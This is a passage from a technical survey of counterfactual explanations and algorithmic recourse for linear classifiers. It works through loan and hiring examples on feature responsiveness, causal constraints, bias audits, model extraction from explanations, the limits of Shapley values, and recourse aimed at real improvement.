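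A proof that no valid change exists is more dependable than a proposed change, because adding realistic constraints can only rule out more changes. The proof would still hold, but the proposed change might no longer be possible. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors use only indisputable constraints, and use the results to flag models that leave some applicants no way to succeed, not to certify that a model is safe.

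A short calculation can prove the same thing for a whole group of people. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, use Farkas' lemma, a theorem which implies that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. For the loan applicant with raise r and extra savings v, the inequalities are

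r ≤ 15,000, v ≤ 1,500 and −r − 5v ≤ −25,000.

Multiplying the three inequalities by 1, 5 and 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2,500, which is impossible, so there is no recourse. The first two multipliers are the weights on salary and savings. The same multipliers also rule out recourse for anyone who earns at most 75,000 and has saved at most 25,000, if the same limits apply to them, because their starting score is no higher.

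Lawless and colleagues search for the largest range of feature values in which nobody has recourse. The search requires the classifier and the constraints but no personal records, so outsiders can use it to audit a published scoring system, such as the one Pennsylvania uses to assess risk in criminal sentencing.

A model that leaves some people no way to get approved may still be the most accurate one available. In an invented example from Kothari and colleagues, the two features are whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60, and nobody can undo either. The most accurate classifier refuses only people with both features. The data include 42 such people, 15 of whom repaid, and none of the 42 can get a loan while the model is in use.

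### Whether highly ranked features can change the decision

American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, and they often choose these by ranking features with Shapley values or LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether changing the listed features could get the applicant approved. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of its permitted changes that would flip the decision. In each change, the person alters only that feature, but other features also change if the constraints specify that they are affected.

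Suppose the form accepts a salary from 0 to 150,000 and savings from 0 to 40,000, and that neither affects the other. The loan applicant needs a salary above 100,000 or savings above 30,000. The responsiveness score, which is the share of a feature's accepted values that would get the loan approved, is then a third for salary and a quarter for savings, although savings have five times the weight. A Shapley value doesn't show whether a feature can change far enough, because for a linear model it is usually the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from its average.

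Cheon and colleagues listed up to four features for each refused applicant. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of Shapley explanations listed no feature that could change the decision by itself. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' failings, because 22.2% of the refused applicants had no recourse and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. Any method that explains every refusal by listing single features would therefore fail in at least 59% of cases. Among the 41% of applicants who could reverse the decision by changing one feature, Shapley values listed such a feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. Removing features that nobody can change before ranking the rest raised the figure for Shapley values to about 72%.

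The results also depend on how the researchers prepared the data. Cheon and colleagues, like Kothari and colleagues, converted continuous amounts into categories so they could check every possibility. This conversion caps how much any one feature can add to the score.

Adding a constraint can raise a feature's responsiveness score, because it may remove mostly changes that would have failed. If the applicant's savings can only rise, for example, the permitted values run from 25,000 to 40,000, and the score for savings goes up from a quarter to two-thirds. A score calculated under minimal constraints is therefore not always an upper bound on a feature's true responsiveness, although Cheon and colleagues describe it as one. Only scores of zero and one are sure to stay the same as constraints tighten, provided some permitted change remains.

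### Features that change although nobody can set them

A feature that an applicant cannot set directly may still change, but freezing it rules that out. Karimi and colleagues therefore divide features into three classes. Actionable features, such as a bank balance, are ones a person can set directly. Mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score, change only when their causes do. Immutable features, such as race, do not change. The last two classes differ only because some features affect others.

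If the loan applicant saves 30% of any raise, as before, the raise needed to reach the boundary depends on how the bank classifies savings.

| Treatment of savings | What happens to savings after a raise | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed at 25,000 | The applicant saves none of the raise | 25,000 |
| Mutable but not actionable | The applicant saves 30% of the raise | 10,000 |
| Immutable | No raise is permitted | No solution |

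The last row follows from Karimi and colleagues' rule that if a feature is immutable, so are all its causes. The rule makes sense for race, where it also prevents an explanation from changing a person's birthplace. Treating savings as immutable would be absurd, because under this rule an explanation could not suggest that the applicant earn more. If savings are actionable, adding 5,000 to them is another way to reach the boundary.

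The formula for frozen features needs only one alteration to respect causal relations. Let t be the total sensitivities, which include the effects that features have on one another, and let d be what the person adds directly to each feature. The score changes by t·d, so the smallest Euclidean action is

d_A = −s t_A / ‖t_A‖².

Actionability determines which features stay in the formula, and causal consistency replaces their weights with total sensitivities. If the applicant can act on both features, the answer is to raise salary by 2,000 and add 4,000 to savings, and the raise adds another 600 to savings. These are the actions the applicant would take, whereas the formula with weights gives the values they would need to submit on the form. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) likewise counts a change as feasible only if it satisfies both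 actionability and causal constraints.

Ignoring causal effects can also produce a false proof that someone has no recourse. The applicant who could get a raise of 15,000 and add 1,500 to savings seemed to have no way to succeed. But if the 1,500 limits only what the applicant can add directly, and savings still grow with salary, a raise of 15,000 alone increases the score by 2.5 × 15,000 = 37,500, which is more than enough.

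When features affect one another, the order of changes can also matter. In *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (2020), Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues look for the order that requires the least effort. In their example, one more point of job skill increases income by 6 units. Someone told to raise skill by 1 and income by 6 should start with skill, because the income then follows without further effort. The method assumes that a later change does not alter a feature the person has already changed. That assumption would be wrong for an applicant who first increases their savings, then gets a raise and saves part of it.

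Age is hard to classify. Karimi and colleagues treat it as actionable, but only upwards, because an applicant can wait. Kothari and colleagues let it rise as a consequence of other changes, so that two more years of account history also make the applicant two years older. If the model has a negative weight on age, a counterfactual explanation that changes only the account history may overstate how much waiting two years would help.

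### From features to actions

Even using a list of actionable features means assuming that people change features one at a time. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) question this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, with the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, which resets their length of employment, or by waiting for a raise, which increases it.

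Suppose the score is income in thousands plus 4 points for each year in the current job, minus 70. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has been in the job for three years scores −8, so a counterfactual explanation might be that an extra 8,000 of income would secure the loan. This is correct if only the income entry on the form changes. But the obvious way to earn more is to change jobs, which resets the years in the job to zero. A new job that pays 10,000 more would lower the score to 60 + 0 − 70 = −10. Staying another year and getting a raise of only 4,000 would bring the score to 54 + 16 − 70 = 0, which is enough for the loan.

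Treating length of employment as a descendant of income would not solve this, because the two ways of earning more have opposite effects on it. Anyone giving advice has to start from a list of actions, such as changing jobs or waiting, and work out how each one changes all the features. Barocas and colleagues add that if an explanation mentions only income, the applicant may not realize that length of employment also counts. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own lists of suggested changes, and propose also listing the features that must stay unchanged.

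The available actions also differ between people. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) ask each person which features they can change and how hard each would be to change. The distance function can then weight each change by its difficulty. If an applicant finds a dollar of savings six times as hard to get as a dollar of salary, savings add only 5/6 of a point per unit of effort, while salary adds 1. The smallest weighted change is then a 25,000 raise rather than an extra 5,000 in savings, ignoring any effect of salary on savings.

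Saying that a feature cannot change has a more serious effect, because it removes that feature's weight from w_A. Budde and colleagues found that these personal restrictions can make recommendations less plausible and much less likely to change the decision, while preferences about difficulty did less harm. They also found that an audit that leaves out personal circumstances can hide that recourse is harder for some social groups than for others. A bank that reports recourse for all its applicants may therefore be relying on an assumption that they can all make the same changes.

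### Resemblance to real cases

A case is plausible if it could easily have come from the data, but a plausible case may not be achievable. Karimi and colleagues point out that real people may match an applicant in everything except for having a higher credit score, but the applicant cannot simply set that score.

To keep counterfactuals for a linear classifier plausible, Salazar and colleagues choose a typical member of the favourable class and require every feature of the altered case to be within a distance ε of that member's value. In the two-feature example, the typical member can be the average of the positive class, (1.5, 0). The altered case is then the nearest point to (−1.5, 0) that reaches the boundary and meets this requirement.

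| Permitted distance ε | Altered case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | (−1.2, 0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.25) | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Tightening the limit first reduces the change to the suppressor and then removes it. Tightening it further pushes the case past the boundary, so the explanation describes a larger change than is needed to alter the decision. Whoever chooses ε is therefore choosing whether the explanation shows the smallest change that would alter the decision or what similar cases with the other decision look like.

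Critics of plausibility worry that explanations may describe the data instead of the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) calls a counterfactual plausible if it is consistent with the data and faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that the two aims are compatible, and that one method designed for plausibility produced more faithful counterfactuals when the model had learned a more plausible representation of the data. With a linear classifier, every row of the table is a true statement about the model, because anyone can calculate the score, but requiring plausibility can still exclude an important row from the explanation.

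### What a frozen feature hides

Nearly every method for giving advice freezes race and sex because nobody should be told to change them. In the formula for frozen features, the weights on those features affect the explanation only through the score s. An applicant therefore gets the same explanation from any two classifiers that give them the same score and have the same weights on the other features, however large the weights on the frozen features are.

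Suppose a second bank uses the rule

salary + 5 × savings − 30,000 × g − 195,000,

where g is 1 for members of an ethnic minority and 0 for everyone else. A minority applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores −25,000, exactly as at the first bank. If g may not change, both banks give the applicant the same explanation, that 25,000 more in salary or 5,000 more in savings would reach the boundary. But at the second bank the same application with g = 0 scores 5,000, and the applicant would have got the loan.

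Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations that favour easy changes may hide that a decision depended largely on race, and may lead people to think the outcome was within their control. American credit rules forbid lenders to leave out a principal reason for a refusal. One method in the official guidance compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people earn 80,000 and have saved 24,000 on average, and a tenth of them belong to the minority. Then the applicant is 5,000 points behind on salary, 5,000 ahead on savings and 27,000 behind on g. This method puts ethnicity first, although it offers the applicant no advice.

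*Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024) recommends that auditors look for protected features in counterfactual explanations as a sign of bias. It also recommends that good counterfactuals never change immutable features. A single explanation cannot do both if the protected feature is immutable. The conflict disappears if the auditor and the applicant get separate explanations with different constraints.

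Salazar and colleagues let race change when they audited a linear classifier that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. For 884 students predicted to fail, the counterfactuals increased the share recorded as white by about 6 percentage points and reduced the shares recorded as Black and Hispanic. They took this as evidence of bias in the model, but they used a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which can change a feature with zero weight if that feature is correlated with the score. A change in race under that distance may reflect differences between students in the data, so the auditor should check the weights or change race by itself.

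An explanation may not mention a protected feature even when that feature is allowed to change, because a change to another feature, such as savings, may count as smaller. An audit for discrimination should therefore change the protected feature deliberately and keep everything else the same. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this with features that stand in for protected characteristics, which it keeps separate from legitimate qualifications. It reports that attribution size alone failed to identify the affected decisions. Audits should include stand-ins because a model with no input for sex may still have weights on words that mostly women use, an example from *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023).

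### Whether implausible inputs spoil an audit

These audits also face the objection that input interventions can create cases that would never occur. For example, changing only the entry for sex might produce a record of a man who has taken maternity leave.

For a linear classifier, the objection fails if the question is whether the rule itself treats the two entries differently. Changing g from 1 to 0 adds 30,000 to the second bank's score for every possible applicant, realistic or not. Requiring plausibility could prevent the auditor from finding this. If everyone in one district belongs to the minority, an applicant from that district with g = 0 resembles nobody in the data, but the auditor can separate the weight on ethnicity from the weight on the district only by including such an applicant in the comparison. To see how many decisions the weight affects, the auditor can start from real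 applications and change g in each.

The objection is much stronger if the auditor wants to know whether men and women receive different scores overall. Suppose a hiring model adds 6 points for women and subtracts 3 for each year of career break, and women in the data have two more years of breaks on average but otherwise match the men. Changing only the entry for sex shows a 6-point advantage for women. But men and women have the same average score, because the extra breaks lower the women's average by 6 points. Both findings are correct, but an auditor who reported only the first would mislead anyone who took it as a comparison of average scores.

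A non-linear model can respond to a change of sex differently for realistic applicants than for unrealistic ones, so the objection to unrealistic cases applies even to claims about the model's rule. An auditor would have to test the change on cases that resemble real applicants both before and after it. Where no such cases exist, the audit cannot show how the model would respond to the change for realistic applicants.

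## What each explanation reveals about the model's sensitivity

An applicant usually cannot inspect a bank's classifier and has only the explanation that comes with the refusal. Some explanations reveal the whole rule, and others little more than one point on the decision boundary.

An applicant given a list of weights knows the direct sensitivity of the score to every feature, for every possible case. Under the loan rule, 5,000 more in savings adds 25,000 to anyone's score. But the effect on the decision depends on the score before the increase, so the applicant also needs the constant and their own features. Someone with a score of −25,000 would reach the boundary, someone with −60,000 would still fall short, and someone with a positive score already has the loan.

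Recovering the weights from a counterfactual explanation is harder than computing the explanation from the weights, and the distance function determines whether the weights can be recovered.

### Recovering the boundary from a counterfactual

In the two-feature example, a single Euclidean counterfactual lets the recipient predict the classifier's decision on every case. The counterfactual moves the case (−1.5, 0) by (0.3, 0.6) to (−1.2, 0.6). The smallest Euclidean move is parallel to the weights, so the weights must be proportional to (1, 2). The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so −1.2 + 2 × 0.6 + b = 0 and the constant b is zero. The original case belongs to the negative class, so its side of the boundary is the negative side.

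Only the overall scale of the weights, which does not affect decisions, is still unknown. For a logistic regression, it can be calculated from a single probability. If the model gave the original case a probability of 27%, its log-odds were −1. Since x₁ + 2x₂ is −1.5 for that case, the true weights are two-thirds of (1, 2).

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual determines the boundary for any number of features, provided the distance is differentiable. Differentiable here means that the distance has no sharp corners except where the change is zero. The Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances qualify, but the sum of absolute changes does not.

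The recipient must also know which distance the explainer used. The Mahalanobis counterfactual moves the same case by (1.5, 0), and a recipient who assumed Euclidean distance would wrongly conclude that x₂ has no weight. Multiplying the move by the inverse of the data covariance matrix gives the correct weights, again proportional to (1, 2). A recipient without the covariance matrix learns only that the boundary passes through (0, 0).

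Under the absolute distance, the refused loan applicant learns that 5,000 more in savings would put them on the boundary, so the boundary passes through a salary of 75,000 and savings of 30,000. If a dollar of either feature adds the same amount to the distance, the applicant can infer that salary has no more weight than savings. But salary could have a fifth of the weight of savings, no weight, or a negative weight.

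Two applicants who compare letters can work out the bank's whole rule. Suppose the second applicant earns 50,000, has saved 20,000 and needs 15,000 more in savings, so the boundary also passes through a salary of 50,000 and savings of 35,000. Compared with the first applicant's boundary point, this one has 25,000 less in salary and 5,000 more in savings, so a dollar of savings must count as much as five dollars of salary. If the second applicant had also earned 75,000, both letters would have given the same boundary point, and the applicants would have learned nothing more by comparing them.

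Otto and colleagues show that for p features and a distance like this one, p + 1 well-chosen cases are enough, as long as the first is not already on the boundary. They conclude that a company wanting to protect its model should use such a distance. That choice also makes it harder for a single applicant to learn how the company treats the other features.

Some explanations go past the boundary by an unknown margin. The move still gives the direction of the weights, but its endpoint no longer gives the constant. *DualCF* (2022) addresses this by requesting a counterfactual explanation of the counterfactual itself. If explanations overshoot to a score of 1 or −1, the case (−1.5, 0) goes to (−1, 1), which then goes to (−1.4, 0.2). The boundary passes through the midpoint of these last two points, (−1.2, 0.6).

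Otto and colleagues' results assume exact counterfactuals, continuous features and no restrictions on which features may change. The last assumption is needed because explanations don't reveal the weights on features that are held fixed.

### Importance scores and decisions

Importance scores such as Shapley values cover every feature, as weights do, but describe a single case. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that these scores explain decisions poorly, because a feature with a large score may not affect the decision and the scores do not show how features affect it. Their counterfactual explanations are minimal sets of changes, like Martens and Provost's word deletions, but they replace features with preset values, such as averages.

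In one of their examples, three features all equal 1 and have preset values of 0. The score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22,

and the system approves any score of at least 1. To find the Shapley values, one starts with all the features at 0, switches them to 1 one at a time, and averages what each switch adds over the six possible orders. The results are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. Yet A₃ never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is 1, the score is high enough without A₃, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever A₃ is. The only counterfactual explanation is to change A₁ and A₂ together.

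One could instead calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, which gives ½, ½ and 0. But the values would be the same if the score were A₁ × A₂, when changing either feature alone would reverse the decision. In a third example, changing A₃ alone reverses the decision, yet its Shapley value is zero because its contributions are positive in some orders and negative in others, and cancel out.

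All three scores multiply features together, which a linear classifier cannot do, so the argument may not carry over to weights. The problem in the third example does not carry over, because a feature's weight moves the score in the same direction in every case and its effects therefore cannot cancel out.

The problem in the first example mostly disappears too. In a linear model, replacing a feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. If some set of replacements reverses the decision, the replacement that moves the score furthest towards the boundary belongs to at least one explanation, because it can take the place of any weaker replacement. The raw weight is a less reliable guide, since a feature with a large weight may already have its preset value. For an applicant with average savings, replacing savings with the average would change nothing, even though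 savings has a weight of 5.

The problem in the second example remains in full. Its two decision rules are the same as the linear rules

A₁ + A₂ − 0.5 > 0 and A₁ + A₂ − 1.5 > 0.

Suppose two linear rules each give two features a weight of 1 but have different constants. Someone with both features would have to lose both to be refused under the first rule, but losing either would be enough under the second. A list of weights leaves out the constant, so it can't show this difference. The objection that weights don't show which changes would alter a decision therefore applies only to weights given alone. With the constant and the person's feature values, a reader can work out which changes would alter it.

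Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same problem in a logistic regression trained on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. Their simulated lender refused anyone with a predicted chance of default above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only income and loan size. Replacing either with its average would have secured approval. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, gave each feature a score of ½ at both thresholds.

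When all 12 features could change, this applicant had 15 counterfactual explanations. Another applicant with the same top-ranked features had six, and the two applicants shared only one. These counts partly reflect how the lender records its data. For example, two of the six explanations differ only in whether they replace the top or the bottom of the applicant's credit-score range.

### Necessary and sufficient features

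Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two ways a feature can matter to a decision. A feature's value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone alters the decision. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the decision while the other features vary. They argue that counterfactual explanations are mainly about necessity and that LIME and SHAP are closer to sufficiency.

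One example is a linear model that gives a positive answer if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, where both features range from 0 to 1. For the case (1, 1), changing one feature alone reverses the answer if x₁ falls below about 0.89 or x₂ falls below 0.5. If every value is equally likely, the degree of necessity is therefore 0.89 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Keeping x₁ at 1 preserves the answer for half of the values of x₂, while keeping x₂ at 1 preserves it for only 11% of the values of x₁. The sufficiency of x₁ is therefore 4.5 times that of x₂, the same as the ratio of their weights, but its necessity is only 1.8 times as great.

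Both measures depend on the range of each feature. If the ranges were unlimited, changing either feature alone could reverse the classification, and holding either one fixed would not guarantee that the classification stayed the same.

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient. They took 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit, ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, and searched for up to eight different counterfactuals per case. On German credit records with 20 features, changing only one of the three top-ranked features produced a counterfactual less than half of the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the other 17 features together almost always produced one.

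They also held one top-ranked feature fixed and let all the others change. On the German and income data, the searches succeeded about as often as before, so the sufficiency of the fixed feature was close to zero. In the Lending Club data, a loan grade that the company assigns to predict repayment dominated the rankings, but even its sufficiency was below 20% with one of the two search methods.

These results are weaker evidence against the rankings than they seem. Changing seventeen features will usually produce more counterfactuals than changing one, and in a model with many features, changes to the others can usually make up for holding one fixed. The measure of necessity also falls when the researchers ask for more counterfactuals, even for the same decision. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six alternatives, and its score in a search for eight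 cannot exceed 75%. Still, the experiment shows that a top-ranked feature did not necessarily decide the case. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise reports that many common methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

Mothilal and colleagues also built importance scores by counting how often counterfactuals change each feature. On the German data, scores from a method that looks for varied counterfactuals correlated below 0.25 with scores from LIME and SHAP. For a linear classifier, such counts can reflect the search method more than the model. If the search minimizes absolute distance, with no limits on the changes and no demand for variety, it changes only one feature. That feature would score 100% and the others zero, even if all the weights are nearly equal.

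### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A weight or a counterfactual explanation describes one trained classifier, and another classifier that predicts just as well may have very different weights. Suppose salaries are normally distributed around 90,000 and people save about 30% of their salary, as they do in Karimi and colleagues' simulation. A rival bank ignores savings and approves anyone who earns more than 90,000. The two banks agree on about 95% of people, because those with high salaries mostly have high savings. If each bank is right about half of the people they disagree on, their rules are equally accurate. Yet the first bank's weights on salary and savings are (1, 5), and the rival's are (1, 0).

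Both banks reject the applicant who earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000. Under the absolute distance, the nearest counterfactual has 5,000 more in savings at the first bank and 15,000 more in salary at the rival. If only those entries change, the extra savings make no difference at the rival bank, and the extra salary still leaves a score of −10,000 at the first bank. To reach both boundaries, the applicant needs 15,000 more in salary and 2,000 more in savings.

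Artelt and colleagues show how to compare two linear models without seeing their weights. If both models put a case in the same class, the angle between their weight vectors equals the angle between the Euclidean counterfactual moves for that case. For this applicant, the moves are about (962, 4,808) and (15,000, 0), which are 79 degrees apart. The two explanations therefore show that the models' weights point in very different directions, even though the models nearly always agree.

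*ElliCE* (2026) warns that models with nearly the best possible fit may yield different ways to change an outcome. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) looks for a single change that works for a whole set of competing models. An applicant who expects the bank to retrain its model, or who plans to apply elsewhere, has a reason to want such a change. The method repeatedly finds the best change within a size limit for a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to the models for which this change works least well. For logistic regressions, the aim is equivalent to maximizing the lowest score in the set. In experiments on six datasets, allowing larger changes generally helped, but requiring the change to work for more varied models could greatly reduce the success rate.

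Retraining can also reorder importance scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and retraining with a different random seed can change which ranks first. They argue that no ranking of collinear features can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order at once.

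The retrained models differ, so the changing rankings are not necessarily mistakes. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of many models and reporting ties. This may give a steadier picture of the data, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs an explanation of the model that produced the refusal.

### When the model is not linear

The gradient of a model's score gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature increases. For a linear classifier, the gradient equals the weights at every input, but for a non-linear model it can differ from one input to another. A non-linear model's decision boundary can also curve, so neither a gradient nor a counterfactual computed for one input is a reliable guide to others.

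Suppose a classifier has the score 1 − x₁² − x₂² and therefore approves only cases inside a circle of radius 1. The case (2, 0) has a score of −3 and a gradient of (−4, 0). Based on the gradient, lowering x₁ by 0.75 should reach the boundary, but the score at (1.25, 0) is still about −0.56. The Euclidean counterfactual is (1, 0). Anyone who used it to recover a straight boundary would expect approval for every case with x₁ below 1, but the classifier refuses (−2, 0). If the search found the nearest approved case, the counterfactual does show that the classifier refuses every case less than one unit from (2, 0).

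Shapley values can be even less informative about a non-linear model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its output for a baseline. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between the baseline and the case.

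Suppose a model f has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a case of 2. The attribution must be f(2) − f(0). If f rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range, the attribution is 1. It is also 1 if f rises from 0 to 2 at the midpoint and then falls to 1. But if each trend continues past 2, a slight increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a class of models is flexible enough to include such shapes, as ordinary neural networks are, these attributions can be no better than guessing at whether a user should raise or lower a feature, or whether the model responds to it at all. The gradient does reveal how the model responds to sufficiently small changes. The theorem concerns the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to guessing in experiments with neural networks on eight datasets. Simpler methods,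 including gradients and LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem explicitly excludes linear models. In these models, a feature's weight equals its attribution divided by the difference between its value and the baseline, unless that difference is zero. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times on altered inputs to answer it.

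### Questions and explanations compared

The table assumes that the reader of a counterfactual explanation knows the distance function, that the counterfactual is exact, and that all features are free to change. It covers linear classifiers, except where it mentions non-linear models.

| Question | Feature weights | One counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the score respond to each input? | Exact for every case | Relative sizes with the Euclidean distance, or with the Mahalanobis distance and the covariance matrix |
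| Would a particular change reverse this decision? | Only with the constant and the case | Yes for the change described, and for any other change if the boundary is recoverable |
| How far is this case from the boundary? | Only with the constant and the case | Yes, in the chosen distance |
| Does the model ignore a feature? | Yes if its weight is zero | An unchanged feature has zero weight under the Euclidean distance, but not necessarily under the absolute or Mahalanobis distance |
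| What would the classifier decide about someone else? | Only with the constant and that person's features | Yes if the boundary is recoverable; the absolute distance usually requires several explanations |
| What probability does a logistic regression give? | Only with the constant and the case | Only if the explanation also includes a probability |
| Would an equally accurate model have the same explanation? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
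| What if the model is non-linear? | The gradient describes small changes around one case | It gives one boundary point and rules out any closer one |
| What would happen if the person really changed? | Requires a causal model | Requires a causal model |

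## From a changed decision to a changed outcome

A lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan, but wants to know who will repay. An applicant may be able to change the decision without becoming more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. In the paper's example, a hospital admits visitors without a Covid test if a model predicts from their vaccinations and symptoms that they are not infected. An infected visitor may get in by taking cough drops, which hide a symptom but don't treat the infection. Vaccination can lower both the predicted and the actual risk of infection.

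### A cause and an effect with the same weight

Suppose an employer wants skilled programmers but cannot observe skill directly. Its model uses each applicant's training, C, and their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, E. Training produces skill, Y, and skill produces activity:

Y = C + U and E = Y + V.

C, U and V are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1.

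Training alone predicts skill with an error variance of 1, and activity equals skill plus an error that also has a variance of 1. The two predict skill equally precisely, so the best prediction is their average, 0.5C + 0.5E. The employer interviews everyone whose score is above zero.

The weights are equal, but the two features affect skill differently. An applicant who raises E by 1 by using a program that posts trivial updates to GitHub adds 0.5 to their score but gains no skill. An applicant who raises C by 1 can expect one more unit of skill and one more unit of activity, so their score rises by 1.

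| Measure | Training, C | GitHub activity, E |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (direct sensitivity) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 2 |
| Total sensitivity of the score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect on skill | 1 | 0 |

The activation pattern even puts activity ahead of training, because activity has the larger covariance with the score.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't reveal the difference either. For an applicant with C = −1 and E = −1, whose score is −1, the Euclidean counterfactual adds 1 to each feature, and the Mahalanobis counterfactual adds 0.67 to training and 1.33 to activity. If the distance is the sum of absolute changes, adding two units to training alone and adding two units to activity alone are equally good answers.

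More records would not help, because exactly the same data could arise if practice on GitHub produced skill and skilled people then sought more training. The best weights would still be 0.5 each, but a unit of GitHub activity would add two-thirds of a unit to skill, and a unit of training would add nothing.

Causal recourse finds the action that changes the decision with the least effort. It accounts for the fact that training raises activity, but its target is still the score. This applicant needs one more unit of training or two more units of activity, so causal recourse recommends activity whenever a unit of activity takes less than half the effort of a unit of training.

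### Recommending only actions that improve the outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup instead look for the action that requires the least effort among those that make the real outcome favourable with at least a chosen probability. Changing a feature can change the outcome only if the feature is one of its causes, so their method never recommends changing an effect of the outcome.

The method has two versions. One needs a complete structural causal model that includes the outcome, and uses everything known about the person to estimate their background factors. The other needs only the causal graph and works with averages for similar people, as one version of causal recourse does.

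Suppose a programmer is qualified if Y is above zero, and the employer wants its advice to give applicants a 90% chance of being qualified. For the applicant with C = E = −1, the equations imply that U + V = 0, so the best estimate of U is zero, with a variance of 0.5. The first version therefore recommends 1.91 more units of training. Training affects GitHub activity, so the second version cannot match people on it. U then keeps its full variance of 1, and the recommendation rises to 2.28 units. One extra unit of training would take the applicant to the decision boundary but leave only a 50% chance of being qualified.

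Advice that improves an applicant's outcome is of limited use if the model still rejects them. For the version based on the causal graph, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup prove that the best original predictor stays accurate on average after people act, provided that there are no hidden common causes and its training data include similar cases. If people's average predicted probability of success after acting is 95% and the threshold is 50%, the model must accept at least 90% of them. Rejected people have predicted probabilities below 50%, so if fewer were accepted, the average could not reach 95% even if everyone accepted had a predicted probability of 100%. The individual version needs a predictor that also uses the person's features from before they acted.

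The researchers compared the methods on four simulated datasets, two of them modelled on hiring and Covid screening. On the three where people could easily change an effect of the outcome, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse had improvement rates close to zero. In the hiring data, both recommended only working on the GitHub profile, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Its advice also kept working when the researchers trained other models of similar accuracy on the same data, whereas advice from the other methods often failed. However, following its advice took much more effort, averaging 4.2 to 4.3 on the researchers' scale, against 1.3 to 1.8 for the alternatives.

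These simulations used correct causal knowledge, which a real employer would rarely have. The focus on improvement can also work against an applicant who is already qualified. A skilled programmer who has never published any code could change the decision by publishing some, which would correct a mistaken rejection without improving the programmer's skill.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept that gaming a model is not always wrong, and that people who want to contest a decision need other explanations. They imagine someone whose predicted Covid risk is high because of a spurious association with their country of origin. That person would benefit from knowing that a different country of origin would have lowered the prediction, even though nobody can change where they come from.

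### Designing a classifier that rewards improvement

Instead of changing the advice, the employer could drop GitHub activity from the classifier. Nobody would then gain by faking it, but the variance of the prediction error would double from 0.5 to 1.

Research on strategic classification studies how people adapt to a classifier and how to design classifiers that account for this. It standardly assumed that changing features never changes the true outcome, an assumption that *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) relaxes. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, had already distinguished gaming from improvement in causal terms. They assume that each person chooses the action that maximizes the benefit from the classifier minus the cost of acting. A classifier rewards improvement if the average outcome is higher after everyone has responded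 to it, and otherwise rewards gaming.

Using only causes of the outcome is not the only way to reward improvement, as Miller and colleagues show with the same three equations as in the programming example. Suppose the score is just E, and raising training by a and activity by b costs

0.5a² − 0.5ab + 0.625b².

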